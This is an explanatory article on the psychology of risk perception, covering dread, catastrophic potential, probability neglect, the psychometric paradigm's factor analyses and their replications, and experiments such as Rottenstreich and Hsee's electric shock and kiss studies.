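# Dread, catastrophic potential and probability neglect in how people judge small risks

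## What are dread, catastrophic potential and probability neglect?

Risk perception is the branch of psychology that studies how people judge hazards, which are activities or technologies that can do harm. The field grew up in the 1970s, when people feared some hazards, above all nuclear power, far more than the likely number of deaths would suggest, but were not very worried about others, such as diagnostic X-rays. Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, psychologists at Decision Research in Eugene, Oregon, found that the feared hazards tend to share certain features, such as the power to kill many people at once. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that strong emotion makes people attend to how bad an outcome is and too little to how likely it is. Slovic argued in *Perception of risk* (1987) that research on risk perception matters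 because well-meant policies may fail if health and safety regulators don't know how people respond to risk.

### Individual risk, expected deaths and uncertainty

Individual risk is the chance that a given person will die from a hazard over a set period, such as a year or a single trip. These chances are usually too small to mean much to people. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, put the odds of a fatal accident on an American car journey at about one in 3.5 million, and at those odds a seat belt hardly seems worth the trouble. But over fifty years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, the same risk adds up to about a one in a hundred chance of death. In a pilot study, people who considered the lifetime figure viewed seat belts more favorably than people who considered one trip at a time.

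The expected number of deaths in a population is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times the number of deaths in it. If everyone faces the same individual risk, this equals that risk times the number of people. Sunstein gives the example of a 1-in-500,000 risk, which one person may sensibly treat as zero but which deserves a regulator's attention if 200 million people face it. The expected number of deaths is then 400. "Expected" means a long-run average, which may not match the number of deaths in any actual year.

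All this assumes that someone can estimate the probabilities. In the technical sense, "risk" means that people can assign probabilities to the outcomes, and "uncertainty" means that they can't. Traffic deaths are a matter of risk because decades of counts exist. In 1980, the chance of a serious reactor accident was much closer to uncertainty, because analysts had to estimate it from models and judgment. The nuclear critic John Holdren, whom Slovic and colleagues quote, thought the analysis was so likely to contain a serious mistake that the tiny computed chance of an accident meant nothing. Without a probability, nobody can calculate expected deaths. Sunstein accepts that people in that position may do well to follow a rule called maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

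The line between risk and uncertainty is not sharp. Writing about the anthrax letters of 2001, Sunstein calls the probability of infection exceedingly low but also says institutions faced an unknown probability of a major health problem. Both can be true, because the few cases up to then were a poor guide to what the attacker would do next.

### Two hazards with the same expected deaths

A hypothetical country of 200 million people faces two hazards over one year. Hazard A gives each person a one-in-a-million chance of death, independently of everyone else, as a rare household accident might. Hazard B has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 200 million people together, and otherwise does nothing.

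Each inhabitant has the same chance of dying from A as from B, and the expected number of deaths is 200 for both. For A, this is 200 million people times a one-in-a-million chance of death. For B, it is a one-in-a-million chance times 200 million deaths. The two differ in how much the toll can vary. Under A, good and bad luck largely cancel out across so many people, so the standard deviation, a measure of how far the toll typically strays from its average, is only about 14 deaths. Under B, either everyone dies or no one does, so the toll is never 200.

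| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Individual risk per year | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 200 | 200 |
| Chance of a year with no deaths | practically nil | 99.9999% |
| Deaths in a bad year | about 240 | 200 million |

Catastrophic potential is a hazard's capacity to kill many people in a single event, and it is the only difference between A and B. Someone who cares only about their own survival has no reason to prefer either, and neither does an official who wants only to minimize expected deaths. Kasperson and colleagues (1988) point out that the technical concept of risk is probability multiplied by magnitude, which implies that society should be indifferent between a likely small harm and an unlikely large one when the products are equal. They add that most people have a much broader idea of risk. People who would rather live with A than with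 B show catastrophe aversion, a preference for many small accidents over one large one when expected deaths are equal.

The characteristics that make a hazard frightening are hard to separate in real cases. In the ratings reported in *Rating the Risks* (1979), nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on every undesirable characteristic in the questionnaire. Simply comparing nuclear power with X-rays therefore cannot show how much of the extra fear comes from catastrophic potential and how much from other characteristics, such as unfamiliarity.

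### Telling the terms apart

Dread is a feeling, which Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) measured in *What makes risk acceptable?* by repeating a questionnaire from 1978. People rate each hazard on a seven-point scale, from risks that people "have learned to live with and can think about reasonably calmly" to those for which they have great dread, on the level of a gut reaction. On another scale, the same people judge whether a hazard kills one person at a time or large numbers at once. The two ratings tend to rise together. Researchers use the name "dread risk" for a statistical factor that is broader than dread itself, because it groups these two ratings with several others, such as lack of control.

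Catastrophic potential is a property of the hazard, so Hazard B would have it even if nobody had heard of it. According to Slovic and colleagues' figures, about one new dam in 300 failed when its reservoir first filled, and engineers typically did not calculate the probability beforehand. A valley full of people can live below such a dam without dreading it. Sharks, by contrast, kill swimmers one at a time and very rarely, yet people dread them.

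Probability neglect, in Sunstein's account, is the tendency of people in the grip of strong emotion to focus on a bad outcome without attending closely to its likelihood. Large differences in probability often still affect their reactions, he says, but far less than standard theory predicts. Identifying neglect requires comparing reactions at different odds, because the term describes how little reactions change when the odds do. Sunstein imagines people who would pay $100 to eliminate a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $900. The expected loss is only 90 cents, but he accepts that risk aversion might explain the payment. The serious problem would arise if they also paid $100 to eliminate a 1-in-100,000 chance of the same loss, when the expected loss is less than a cent.

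People can neglect probability without feeling dread. Sunstein quotes a lottery player who, on hearing that the odds were one in 76 million, replied that it was just a number and that he would win. People who treat a small risk as if it were zero also neglect its probability, so neglect does not always mean too much fear. A person can also dread plane crashes without neglecting their probability, and feel much better on an airline that has a tenth as many. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, claim that fear and anxiety cause people to neglect probability. Experiments are needed to test that claim, because the definitions do not settle it.

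### Three reasons to fear a risk more than an expert does

Suppose an expert says that Hazard B is no worse than Hazard A, but three citizens, Ruth, Owen and Mira, all fear B more.

Ruth thinks the expert is wrong and the true chance is nearer to one in a thousand. If she is right, expected deaths from B are 200,000 and her fear is well founded. Owen accepts one in a million, but he would be just as frightened at one in a billion, where expected deaths are 0.2. Mira also accepts one in a million, but she would be less afraid if the chance were smaller. She ranks B above A because B would leave no survivors and no country, which she counts as a further loss beyond the individual deaths.

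All of them might sign the same petition, and a pollster who asked only how worried they were could not tell them apart. Good evidence for the one-in-a-million figure would calm Ruth but not Owen or Mira, who already believe it. An official who sees reassurance fail therefore learns little about which of the two he is dealing with. To find out, he has to vary the probability and see whether the fear changes with it.

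Mistakes like Ruth's are common. Slovic and colleagues describe studies in which students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judged homicide to be about as frequent a cause of death as stroke, when stroke killed about 11 times as many people. They trace such errors to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event frequent if examples come easily to mind. The two newspapers they cite ran about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, though disease killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide. They are cautious about saying that news coverage causes these errors, because readers' concerns may also shape what newspapers print.

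Owen's reaction is harder to identify in real cases. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who defends burying nuclear waste in a salt bed by going through the ways it could leak and showing how improbable each one is. His listeners may conclude only that they had not realised so many things could go wrong. They may now think a leak is more likely, as Ruth would, or they may have stopped considering how likely it is. In principle, Sunstein distinguishes availability, which leads people to misjudge how likely a harm is, from probability neglect, in which that likelihood loses its importance to them. He admits that in practice it will often be hard to know which is at work.

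Death statistics leave out much about a risk. Slovic and colleagues mention whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether it threatens future generations, and whether the benefits go to those who bear it. They also cite a study of patients facing surgery for lung cancer, who cared as much about the chance of dying during the operation as about its effect on their life expectancy. An average number of years lived does not capture that concern. Some disagreements over risk may also be partly about what the word means. In *Rating the Risks*, experts' ratings of riskiness followed annual deaths so closely that the experts seem to have treated the two as the same thing, while lay people's ratings followed them only moderately. Fischhoff suggests in *Risk* that people may disagree more about what risk is than about how large it is. The view that lay people differ from experts because they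 weigh legitimate values that death counts omit is called rival rationality.

### Why only two of the reasons can be errors about risk

Ruth's estimate can be wrong because there is a true figure to compare it with. Owen may have every fact right, but he is inconsistent, because he treats two chances alike while knowing that one is a thousand times larger than the other. Sunstein makes the same criticism of anyone who regards a 1% chance of some harm as nearly equivalent to a 99% chance of it. Mira has made neither mistake. Her view that the loss of a whole country is worse than the same number of scattered deaths is open to moral argument and may be wrong, but mortality figures are not evidence against it.

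Even Ruth and Owen may not be wrong. Ruth's estimate is a mistake if the expert's is better, but experts make mistakes too. Slovic and colleagues report a test in which seven internationally known engineers estimated the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each gave a range meant to have an even chance of containing that height, and none of the seven ranges did. If nobody knew the probability of Hazard B, Owen would be facing uncertainty and could defend himself by appealing to maximin. But he has accepted the figure of one in a million, so he needs a different defence.

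Most real people are a mixture of these characters, and researchers disagree about the proportions. Slovic and colleagues write that public fears of nuclear power should not count as irrational, partly because the facts are in dispute and experts have been wrong before. Sunstein sees some truth in rival rationality but doubts that it explains most of the gap between experts and the public. When people fear sharks or terrorism far more than experts do, he thinks probability neglect is a large part of the reason. He writes that a democratic government should respond to people's "reflective values, not to their blunders". Hardly anyone on either side would object to that, but it is hard to decide which reactions are values that should guide policy and which are blunders that a government should try to correct. The question arose over reactors and toxic waste, and people now face it over artificial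 intelligence.

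## Which features make a risk seem worse than its death toll?

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr used accident and spending statistics to estimate how much risk people will accept for a given benefit. He assumed society had found a roughly optimal balance between risk and benefit by trial and error, so people accepted the risks they already ran. Economists call this method revealed preference. Starr measured risk as deaths per hour of exposure. He measured the benefit of a voluntary activity, such as skiing, by what people spent on it, and the benefit of an involuntary one, such as using electric power, by what it added to their income. Accepted risk seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. The public also seemed willing to accept voluntary risks "roughly 1000 times" greater than involuntary ones.

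Starr's ratio of a thousand came from very few data points. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, found only four on the involuntary side: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards and had placed them arbitrarily on the benefit scale, so Otway and Cohen left them out and fitted new curves. Risk now rose with about the sixth power of benefit for involuntary activities, but only with the power 1.8 for voluntary ones. The ratio can stay constant only if both curves rise at the same rate. At these rates, each doubling of the benefit would shrink the ratio about twentyfold, until the curves crossed and it disappeared. Otway and Cohen also had little confidence in their own curves, because moving a single point could change them greatly and the points were uncertain. Starr valued electric power at about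 $1,000 a year per person, while Otway and Cohen got about $100 by starting from the industry's output. They concluded that any numerical ratio would be speculative.

The method itself is also a problem, because accident statistics record the risks people ran, which may differ from the risks they thought they were running. Someone who takes a factory job without knowing that the fumes are poisonous has not accepted that risk. Voluntary and involuntary activities also differ in more than choice. A skier has some control over how he skis, knows roughly what can go wrong, and won't kill many other people if he falls. Otway and Cohen thought that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk matter to people, but Starr's data could not show how much each of them matters.

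### Asking people directly

In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two colleagues surveyed 76 people, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their spouses. They asked about 30 activities and technologies, from food coloring and swimming to handguns and nuclear power. In their approach, known as the psychometric paradigm, people rate many hazards on many characteristics, and researchers use statistics to find which characteristics go with perceived risk.

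Fox-Glassman and Weber, who later reused the list and nearly all the wording, describe the tasks. Some respondents judged the risk of dying from each item, and others judged its benefits to society. Those judging risk ranked the items, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item twice as risky got 20. They had to count indirect deaths, such as those of miners who dig coal for power stations, and ignore benefits.

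Everyone then judged whether each risk was acceptable at its present level and, if it was too high, how many times safer the activity would have to be. Dividing the risk score by that number gives an acceptable level of risk. When Fox-Glassman and Weber ran the survey in 2013, motor vehicles had a risk score of 50 and people wanted them to be 7.9 times safer, so the acceptable level was about 6.3. Finally, everyone rated each hazard from 1 to 7 on nine characteristics:

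- how voluntary the risk is
- how soon it does harm
- how well the people exposed to it know the risk
- how well science knows it
- how far skill or care can control it
- how new it is
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- how much people dread it
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

The researchers averaged the answers to give each hazard one score per question, then measured how closely the scores rose and fell together. They used correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. Perceived risk had almost no relation to perceived benefit. The level of risk people would accept rose with benefit, as Starr had claimed, but the correlations were only 0.42 among people who had judged risks and 0.31 among those who had judged benefits.

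Voluntariness did worse, with a correlation of 0.08 with perceived risk, and newness and control did no better. Only dread and the likelihood of death correlated strongly with perceived risk, at 0.64 and 0.67 in absolute value. Starr was writing about which risks people accept, not which they consider large, so this doesn't refute him. But it does mean that people can call a risk involuntary without thinking it especially large.

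### How factor analysis works

Several of the nine characteristics overlap. For instance, hazards that people rate as new also tend to be ones they think science does not understand. Factor analysis is a statistical method for replacing many overlapping measures with a few. Pupils with high marks in algebra, for example, might usually have high marks in geometry and physics, and marks in French and Spanish might go together in the same way. Two scores, one for mathematics and science and one for languages, would then give most of the information in the five marks.

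In the 1978 study, the hazards correspond to the pupils and their nine average ratings to the marks. The method combines the ratings into a weighted sum, called a factor, with the weights chosen to capture as much as possible of the differences between hazards. It then builds a second factor, uncorrelated with the first, to capture as much as possible of the remaining differences.

A characteristic's loading is its correlation with a factor, and the square of the loading is the share of the characteristic's variation that the factor accounts for. In 1978, ratings of dread had loadings of 0.67 and 0.60 on the two factors. The squares are 0.45 and 0.36, so together the factors accounted for 81% of the variation in dread between hazards. They accounted for 80% of the variation across all nine characteristics.

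The computer calculates only the weights, and researchers name the factors. Fischhoff and colleagues chose "technological risk" and "severity", which later papers renamed unknown risk and dread risk. Researchers can also rotate the axes, which changes each characteristic's weight on each factor but not how much variation the two factors explain together. Dread risk therefore summarizes how average ratings vary across a particular list of hazards, and it can include only characteristics that researchers put in the questionnaire.

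### Slovic's map of hazards

Slovic's 1987 article *Perception of risk* made the two factors famous with a map of about eighty hazards. The map used ratings from a longer questionnaire with 18 characteristics, so its axes differ somewhat from those of 1978. Hazards score high on dread risk if people rate them as dreaded, uncontrollable, fatal, catastrophic and involuntary, and also if they seem unfair or threaten future generations. They score high on unknown risk if they are new, hard to observe and slow to do harm, and if neither scientists nor the people exposed know the risk well.

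| | Low dread risk | High dread risk |
|---|---|---|
| High unknown risk | Diagnostic X-rays, microwave ovens, water chlorination | Nuclear power, DNA technology, radioactive waste |
| Low unknown risk | Motor vehicles, bicycles, power mowers | Commercial aviation, large dams, nerve gas |

DNA technology meant genetic engineering, which was then new. X-rays and nuclear power can both expose people to radiation, and Fox-Glassman and Weber's respondents thought that the people exposed knew the risks of the two about equally well. But they rated X-rays 2.0 and nuclear power 6.0 on the scale from single deaths to mass deaths, and 2.5 and 5.3 on dread. Radiation alone cannot explain why people fear nuclear power so much more than X-rays.

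Dread risk is the better of the two axes for predicting what lay people want done about a hazard. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1986) report in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that the higher a hazard scored on dread risk, the riskier lay people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted government to regulate it.

Unknown risk is more closely related than dread risk to how people react to an accident. For 30 hazards, Slovic and colleagues asked 78 students to imagine an accident that killed one or two people and rate how much it would serve as a warning that similar or worse accidents might follow. The ratings correlated 0.71 with unknown risk, 0.58 with dread risk, and 0.92 with the two factors combined.

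In another study, 21 women rated ten imaginary accidents, including a bus that skidded on ice, killing 27 people, and a partial reactor meltdown that killed one. They based their ratings of suffering mostly on the number of deaths. Their ratings of how much an accident would worry them, and how much effort should go into preventing another, depended instead on how much they learned from it about the hazard. People learn little about buses from a skid on ice, but after a meltdown they may reasonably wonder whether the engineers understand their reactors. A strong reaction to a single death from a poorly understood technology can therefore be a response to evidence about future deaths.

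### Lay people and experts on nuclear power

Slovic and colleagues compared a small group of experts on risk with three lay groups: League members and their spouses, college students, and members of the Active Club, a business and professional organization. The table shows the groups' rankings of five of the 30 hazards, with 1 as the riskiest.

| | Experts | League of Women Voters | Students | Active Club |
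|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 20 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| X-rays | 7 | 22 | 17 | 24 |
| Motor vehicles | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Smoking | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Handguns | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Lay people and experts ranked most of the familiar causes of death similarly. They differed widely on nuclear power and X-rays, and the experts were much more worried about X-rays than any lay group was. The lay groups also disagreed with each other. The club members ranked nuclear power eighth, so the contrast that writers on risk often quote, between first place among lay people and twentieth among experts, depends on which lay group is used.

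The League members' and students' estimates of deaths from nuclear power in an average year were among the lowest for any hazard on the list. But when the researchers asked about a disastrous year, the estimates rose far more steeply for nuclear power than for familiar hazards such as cars.

These answers are consistent with each other. Suppose a woman thinks nuclear power kills ten people in a normal year, but that an accident once a century will kill 50,000. Over a hundred years that comes to about 51,000 deaths, or 510 a year. An analyst who checked only her figure for a normal year might find it accurate and decide her fear was irrational, but by her estimates normal years account for only about 2% of the expected deaths.

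So people who rank nuclear power first may be right about its ordinary death toll. They may be wrong about how many people a disaster would kill or how often one would happen, or they may give a disaster extra weight because of its size. The questionnaires could not show which, because people estimated the deaths in a disastrous year but not how likely such a year was, so Ruth, Owen and Mira could all have given the same answers.

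Lay people do take ordinary death tolls into account when they judge risk. Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, reanalyzed a large set of ratings that Slovic and colleagues had collected from 175 people. They used regression, which estimates how much each characteristic matters when the others stay the same. People rated hazards with more expected deaths in an average year as clearly riskier, and only the threat to future generations mattered more. But expected deaths had almost no effect on dread. Gregory and Mendelsohn warn managers that making a technology statistically safer may do little to reduce dread or win public support.

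### Which features matter by themselves?

When Gregory and Mendelsohn looked at voluntariness alone, involuntary hazards got higher dread ratings. But the effect almost disappeared once they accounted for other characteristics, such as fairness and the benefits people get. They suggest that voluntariness may only stand in for these characteristics. Newness lost most of its effect in the same way. Catastrophic potential still raised dread, but overall it did not raise perceived risk. The researchers attribute this to hazards such as smoking and drinking, which have some of the highest perceived risk but kill people one at a time.

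Voluntariness may still matter. Fox-Glassman and Weber ran a similar regression on their 2013 data and got nearly the opposite result. Involuntariness and newness each raised perceived risk, while dread and the likelihood of death had no clear effect of their own. Hazards that people can control also came out as riskier, which is hard to believe as a general rule. They were trying to separate the effects of nine overlapping characteristics with only 30 hazards, so small changes in the data can change which characteristics appear to matter. An ethical argument that involuntary risks deserve extra weight would in any case need a different kind of support.

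Perceived benefit also complicates the ratings. The 1978 study found almost no relation between perceived risk and benefit, and so did Fox-Glassman and Weber. But Gregory and Mendelsohn found that, with other characteristics held constant, people rated things that bring pleasure or economic gain lower on both risk and dread. They think people subtract the benefits from the harm even when asked only about harm. If so, a low risk rating for X-rays may partly reflect their benefits.

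Averaging might also hide a relation between risk and benefit. Slovic and colleagues describe a study by Tiemann and Tiemann that grouped people by how they related the two. Some people saw certain activities as high in both risk and benefit, and other activities as low in both. Others had polarized views and thought that beneficial activities were also safe. If a sample contains both kinds of people, the opposite patterns can cancel out, so that the averages show no relation even though most individuals have one.

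### Averages and individuals

Slovic and colleagues tested how far their results applied to individuals, using the answers of the 95 lay people in the three groups. Across the 30 hazards, average dread correlated 0.68 with average perceived risk. They then checked, for each hazard, whether the people who dreaded it more also thought it riskier. The typical correlation was only 0.19. Squaring these correlations shows that dread accounts for 46% of the variation in average perceived risk across hazards, but less than 4% of the variation in how individuals rate the same hazard.

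Averaging explains part of the gap. Individual quirks, such as misreading a question or avoiding extreme numbers, largely cancel out in the mean of 95 answers. The two figures also measure different things, because 0.68 comes from comparing hazards and 0.19 from comparing people. If everyone dreads nuclear power equally, dread cannot explain why some people consider it riskier than others do, but it might still explain why they all consider it risky.

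The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that averaging people's ratings makes the psychometric paradigm look much more powerful than it is. In 2007, Bronfman and colleagues examined how much of its explanatory power depends on averaging and how much on comparing hazards instead of people. Results for individuals are better when people in the sample disagree. Slovic and colleagues cite a survey of 367 people by Gardner and colleagues, who recruited both nuclear engineers and members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group. Gardner's team found many of the same relations between perceived risk and the characteristics of nuclear power among individuals as earlier studies had found using averages. The paradigm seems good at predicting which hazards a group will fear, but much weaker at predicting which members of the group will fear them most.

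Even a strong correlation doesn't show that dread makes people think a hazard is riskier. They might dread it because they already think it is risky, or distrust of the industry might cause both reactions. Slovic and colleagues proposed an experiment that could help, in which people would judge invented hazards whose features, such as catastrophic potential and scientific uncertainty, vary independently. The researchers admitted that some combinations might not exist in reality and would be hard to judge.

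Questionnaires can also prompt concerns that people wouldn't raise themselves. When Earle and Lindell asked open-ended questions about hazardous industrial sites, nobody mentioned future generations, according to Slovic and colleagues. Yet this factor was the strongest predictor of both dread and perceived risk in Gregory and Mendelsohn's analysis. People may care about future generations but need a reminder, or they may give high ratings on this question to any hazard that already alarms them.

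### Do the two factors hold up?

Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited respondents through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. After dropping eight people who had clearly not read the instructions, they had 75, about as many as in 1978, but only 33 judged risk. The ranking of hazards by perceived risk had changed little in 35 years, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two studies. Handguns now ranked first and nuclear power second.

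Other results did not replicate. In 1978, people had wanted larger reductions in the risks they considered greater, but in 2013 this relation was weak and statistically insignificant. Handguns had by far the highest risk score, but on average people rated the present level of risk from handguns as about acceptable. The relation between benefit and acceptable risk also disappeared. Fox-Glassman and Weber point out that many of the actual risks had fallen since the 1970s and that their sample was more diverse than the League, but they could not tell how much each difference had contributed.

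Two factors again summarized the nine characteristics well, accounting for 84% of the variation, but the characteristics loaded on them differently than before. The table gives the loadings in both years, with signs aligned so that a high positive number means the characteristic goes with a high score on the factor.

| Characteristic | Unknown risk, 1978 | Dread risk, 1978 | Unknown risk, 2013 | Dread risk, 2013 |
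|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Delayed | 0.70 | −0.45 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 0.88 | −0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Unknown to science | 0.88 | −0.28 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Uncontrollable | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| New | 0.87 | −0.14 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Catastrophic | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Fatal | 0.11 | 0.91 | −0.70 | 0.67 |

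In 1978, involuntariness and lack of control belonged mainly to unknown risk. By 2013, lack of control had moved to dread risk and involuntariness was split evenly between the two. Fox-Glassman and Weber acknowledge that both samples are too small for an exact comparison, but Slovic had already placed both characteristics under dread risk on his map in the 1980s. Nuclear power had been an outlier on both factors, but by 2013 it ranked only tenth of the 30 hazards on unknown risk.

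Unknown risk did not make hazards seem more deadly, either. Fox-Glassman and Weber found that perceived risk rose with dread risk but fell as unknown risk increased. This makes sense for a list that includes handguns, smoking and motor vehicles, whose dangers most people understand. When something goes wrong, a poorly understood hazard may alarm people without making them expect many deaths.

*Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) analysed three surveys of the American public about COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them, which differ a good deal from the hazards on the original list. Catastrophic impact, dread and fatal consequences always fell under dread risk, and ignorance among the public and among scientists always fell under unknown risk. But for two of the four hazards, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor. A person who feels unable to avoid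 a disease, or pushed into a vaccination, does not necessarily dread it or think that little is known about it. Since Starr, writers on risk have often treated involuntariness as one of the main reasons people fear some hazards more than others. The factor it belongs to has varied between studies, whereas dread, fatality and catastrophic potential have grouped together much more consistently.

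## Do frightened people ignore how likely the harm is?

The surveys behind Slovic's map asked people how risky a hazard seemed but didn't test whether their answers changed with the odds. So they can't show how many people are like Owen, who is as frightened at one in a billion as at one in a million. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein collected experiments that did vary the odds and added one of his own. He argues that under intense emotion "people tend to focus on the adverse outcome, not on its likelihood".

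He concedes that large differences in probability often matter, and that people pay more attention to probability when they can see what they would give up for a precaution. He cites an unpublished study by Matthew Harrington in which frequent travelers would give up less money and waiting time than other people to reduce the small risk of a plane crash. He also expects markets to treat a risk of one in 10,000 differently from a risk of one in a million, even if survey respondents do not.

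Sunstein makes two empirical claims that are easily confused. The first is that people respond too weakly to differences between small probabilities, whether or not they feel strongly about the outcome. The second, which is the only one about fear, is that strong emotion weakens this response further.

### What an experiment would have to show

A woman who would pay $5 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of death should pay about $50 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance, which is ten times larger, because sums this small hardly change what else she can afford. Willingness to pay, the most a person says they would pay for a stated reduction in risk, should rise nearly in proportion to the reduction. If she offers only $7 to remove the larger risk, she is giving probability too little weight.

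Her $7 would not prove that fear is the cause, since she might respond just as weakly to the chance that her washing machine will break. Testing whether emotion is the cause requires four groups. Two consider a frightening outcome, one at high odds and one at low odds, and the other two consider a milder outcome at the same odds. Emotion may be the reason if payments rise fourfold with the odds for the milder outcome but hardly at all for the frightening one. If they rise equally little for both, emotion probably isn't the reason.

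### Flat responses without strong emotion

In Sunstein's review, some of the studies where probability affected people's answers least were not designed to frighten anyone. The economist Howard Kunreuther and his colleagues asked what people would pay for insurance against risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in ten million. The average premium did not vary. It also did not vary much between risks of 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000, although the first is about a hundred times the last. However, each person saw only one risk. Most people know that one in 100,000 is worse than one in a million, but someone who sees only one of those figures may simply think of it as small.

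People often respond weakly to differences in probability even when they can compare the risks. When the British economist Michael Jones-Lee and colleagues asked the same people how much they would pay for different reductions in the risk of death, more than 40% offered the same amount despite a large difference in probability. In a later study of serious injuries, Jones-Lee's team found that people would pay only 20% more to cut the risk by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000, when they should have paid about three times as much. Sunstein reports similarly weak responses to the chance of illness from eating oysters and to pesticide residues on fresh produce. In a study of hazardous waste, people offered less as the reduction in risk grew.

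Many people don't ask for the odds. In one of the studies Sunstein cites, people deciding whether to buy warranties did not mention the chance of needing a repair as a reason for their choice. In another, people making hypothetical business decisions rarely asked for data on probabilities.

Nearly all of these studies are surveys about imaginary payments, and Sunstein says it is unclear how far people neglect small differences in probability when they choose jobs or products. He cites work by the economist W. Kip Viscusi showing that risky jobs pay a wage premium and that car prices reflect differences in the chance of serious harm. Both results could occur even if most people ignored these differences, because a minority who compare accident records can shift wages and prices. The surveys may therefore be a poor guide to prices even if they describe the typical buyer accurately.

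These findings make it harder to show that fear causes people to ignore probability. If calm people offer the same premium for risks that differ a hundredfold, fear isn't needed to explain why frightened people do the same.

### Treating a small risk as zero

Gary McClelland and colleagues studied insurance against unlikely losses and found that people fell into two groups. Below some threshold of probability, people treated the risk as zero and would pay little or nothing to insure against it. Above the threshold, they would pay far more than the expected loss.

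An average can hide this split. Suppose the expected loss is $4, and half the people in a survey would pay nothing for insurance while the other half would pay $20. The mean is $10, so a researcher who looks only at means may conclude that people overreact to the risk, although half of them ignore it. The mean can also rise sharply without any change in the odds if, for example, a news story makes people notice a risk they had been ignoring.

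People do not always overreact to a risk of death. In one study, when people learned that their chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per car trip, or one in four million, 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. Dying in a car crash is as bad as dying in a plane crash, but such a small probability made the risk seem not worth bothering about. Their choice may have been reasonable for a single trip, but Slovic and colleagues showed that the risk adds up over a lifetime of driving.

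In another study, interviewers asked children and adolescents about an accident in which a car fell into a lake and a seat belt trapped the woman inside. One child said that people should not wear belts "in that case", then that they should wear them in case of an accident. When the interviewer returned to the people who get trapped, the child again said that they should not. The answer depended on which accident the child had in mind, and the child never considered which kind was more common. Sunstein suspects that adults sometimes reason the same way. Fear may make this worse, but nothing in the interview suggests that the child was afraid.

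### Paying to avoid an electric shock

Sunstein's main evidence about emotion comes from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001). Rottenstreich and Hsee distinguished affect-rich outcomes, which arouse strong feelings, from affect-poor ones, such as winning or losing a modest sum. "Affect" is psychologists' word for the quick feeling of good or bad that something evokes. In one experiment, some people imagined being due to take part in a study with some chance of a brief, painful but harmless electric shock, while others imagined some chance of a $20 penalty. Both groups said how much they would pay to avoid taking part.

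| Chance of the bad outcome | Median payment to avoid losing $20 | Median payment to avoid a shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

When the chance rose 99-fold, the median payment to avoid losing $20 rose 18-fold, but the median payment to avoid the shock rose by less than half. The responses to the penalty were not fully rational either, since a 1% chance of losing $20 is an expected loss of only 20 cents. Sunstein called these responses consistent with the standard model, but Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009) acknowledge in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* that fully rational people would have raised their payments much more than 18-fold.

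A third group considered a shock that was certain, and their median payment was $19.86, according to Zeckhauser and Sunstein. So raising the chance from 1% to 99% added only $3, while the last percentage point added nearly $10. People who ignored probability altogether would have paid the same in all three groups. Rottenstreich and Hsee's narrower claim fits these figures well. They argued that when outcomes are affect-rich, people are especially sensitive to the change from no chance to a small chance and from near certainty to certainty, but less sensitive to changes in between.

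If avoiding a shock that is sure to happen is worth $19.86, avoiding a 1% chance of it is worth about 20 cents and avoiding a 99% chance about $19.66. People offered 35 times that amount to avoid the 1% chance, but only about half that amount to avoid the 99% chance. Sunstein writes mainly about overreaction because he is interested in remote dangers, but if emotion makes people less sensitive to probability, it should also make them do too little about very likely dangers.

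It is also unclear whether emotion caused the difference between the shock and the penalty. People can easily work out that 1% of a $20 penalty is 20 cents, but a shock has no price, so they have to guess what avoiding it is worth. Each person also saw only one probability, with nothing to compare it to. This could make their payments vary little with probability even if the shock left them calm. It would be fairer to compare the shock with something dull that is also hard to price, such as an hour of filling in forms.

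### The replication that failed

In another experiment in the same paper, 40 people chose between a kiss from their favorite film star and $50. The kiss was preferred by 7 of the 20 people (35%) who were certain to get their choice, and by 14 of the 20 (70%) who had only a 1% chance of getting it. Rottenstreich and Hsee had predicted this reversal because, on their theory, an affect-rich prize should lose less of its appeal than money when it becomes unlikely.

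Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated the kiss experiment in *Many Labs 2*, a project that tested 28 published findings on people from 36 countries and territories. Reviewers approved the methods in advance. Among 7,218 participants, 47% preferred the kiss when it was unlikely, compared with 51% when it was certain. The effect size (Cohen's *d*, where zero means no difference between the groups) was −0.08, which is very small and in the opposite direction to the original 0.74.

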